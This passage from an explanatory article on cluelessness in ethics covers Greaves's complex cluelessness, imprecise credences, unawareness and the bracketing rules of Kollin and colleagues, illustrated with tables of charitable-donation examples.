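Greaves calls cases with this symmetry "simple" cluelessness and thinks they pose no real problem. In "complex" cluelessness, there are reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators have reasonably good data on how many young children the nets save. But a child who survives may live another 60 years and have children of her own, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. A larger population might be good or bad for everyone else, and the total effect on other people may well exceed the benefit to the child. The political scientist Emily Clough has also worried that when outsiders pay for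 health services, governments may provide fewer and citizens may demand fewer.

The stories about the old lady were mirror images, but the case for thinking that the world has too many people draws on different facts from the case for thinking that it has too few. Greaves therefore denies that an agent must be equally confident in the two cases, so we can no longer use indifference to set b to zero.

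*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. It is hard to find an act with no systematic tendencies. Helping the old lady might set an example for other people, or it might encourage her to cross busy roads more often.

Greaves says complex cases are everywhere, including decisions about jobs, children and wars. Most people make such decisions without much distress, relying on judgment that is partly arbitrary. She takes this as a sign that donors' discomfort may have another source.

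### When an agent has no single probability

Greaves explores the idea that an agent in a complex case should have imprecise credences, so that a set of probability functions represents her opinion instead of a single one. If the functions in the set put b anywhere from −2 to 1, the visibly better act's expected lead ranges from −1 to 2, and its advantage over a coin toss ranges from −0.5 to 1.

This differs from a tie, which a bonus worth 0.1 units on either act would break. Here, adding that bonus to the visibly better act changes the range to −0.9 to 2.1, so that act is still better according to some functions in the set and worse according to others.

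An agent can turn a set of probability functions into advice in several ways. A liberal rule forbids an act only if every function in the set favors the same alternative over it, so it permits both acts. A strict rule forbids an act if even one function favors an alternative, so it forbids both. Greaves finds a third approach more promising, on which there is no fact about which act is permissible. None of the three gives the agent a reason to think that following the visible effects does better than a coin toss.

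Hájek thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for this predicament because it implies that the agent is ignorant of some fact. There may be no fact about which act is better from her own point of view, and she may know this.

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the agent to choose a single value for b and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right. But then an agent who chooses −0.9 should follow the visible effects and one who chooses −1.1 should do the opposite, although the arguments about population are far too imprecise to distinguish the two values.

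Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give numbers for a similar choice in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In their example, taken from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a donor can pay for malaria nets or give to a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
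| Donate to nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If she pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%, and the expected total is 6. If she pays for nets, population growth might raise that chance to as much as 80%, so the expected total lies between −60 and 15. The nets are better only if the chance stays below 36%, so a rise of six percentage points is enough to cancel their advantage, even though the 10 units for the child are certain.

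### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unlike the donor in this example, people who care about everyone's welfare usually don't know what might go wrong, DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, because they cannot conceive of many of the futures their acts might affect. They therefore cannot assign probabilities to these futures, and he doubts that intuitive judgments account for them accurately enough. He concludes that, given this unawareness, we cannot say whether any strategy has better expected consequences than another.

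An agent with a universal prior would never be unaware of a computable world, but no real agent can calculate with such a prior.

A natural objection is that unknown effects should not change a comparison of actions. If a person has evidence that these effects favor one action, she can adjust her estimate, and if she has none, she can treat them as balanced. Defenders of the argument answer that not knowing which action the effects favor is no evidence that they balance. This repeats the disagreement between Lenman and Greaves, but here nobody can describe the effects. In June 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which announced an essay contest on the argument, stated that the argument had met with "no definitive critique".

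### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Many people would still give to the malaria charity because they think its clear benefits should decide the matter when everything else is unclear. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. In the simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, we consider each beneficiary separately and ignore any for whom it is unclear which act is better. In the donation case, this means ignoring future people, which favors the nets by 10 to 1.

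This version can recommend an act that is certain to do less good. Suppose two projects affect three villages, and the donor has no idea how likely a flood is.

| | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, flood | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Project A, no flood | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Project B, flood | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Project B, no flood | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which project is better for village 2 and which is better for village 3. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores both villages and recommends project A because it does 1 unit more good in village 1, even though project B does more good overall whether or not there is a flood.

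Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one act is clearly at least as good. Project B is clearly better for the three villages together, so top-down bracketing recommends it. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) has since defended the simpler version as a "person-centered" response to cluelessness.

Both versions can also rank a donor's options in a circle. In the next table, each question mark stands for an effect that could be anything from −10 to 10, independently of the others.

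| | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0 | ? | 1 |
| Project B | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Project C | ? | 1 | 0 |

The donor can compare A with B only in village 1, where B is better. She can compare B with C only in village 2, where C is better, and C with A only in village 3, where A is better. If she paid a small fee for each switch, she could end up with her original project and less money. Kollin and colleagues answer that the donor can avoid such losses by applying bracketing to a whole sequence of choices. When all three projects are available at once, a rule they discuss for cyclical rankings permits her to choose any of them.

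Bracketing would have large practical effects, since Kollin and colleagues think it favors helping people now over trying to improve the distant future. But it doesn't change the expected totals. In the donation case, the nets are still expected to do between 66 units worse and 9 units better than the wish after the donor sets future people aside. Kollin and colleagues allow that their rankings may be about which act to choose, not which act is better. The rankings give the donor a way to decide, but no more reason than before to expect a higher total than a coin toss would give her, unless she also assumes that the effects she has set aside balance out.
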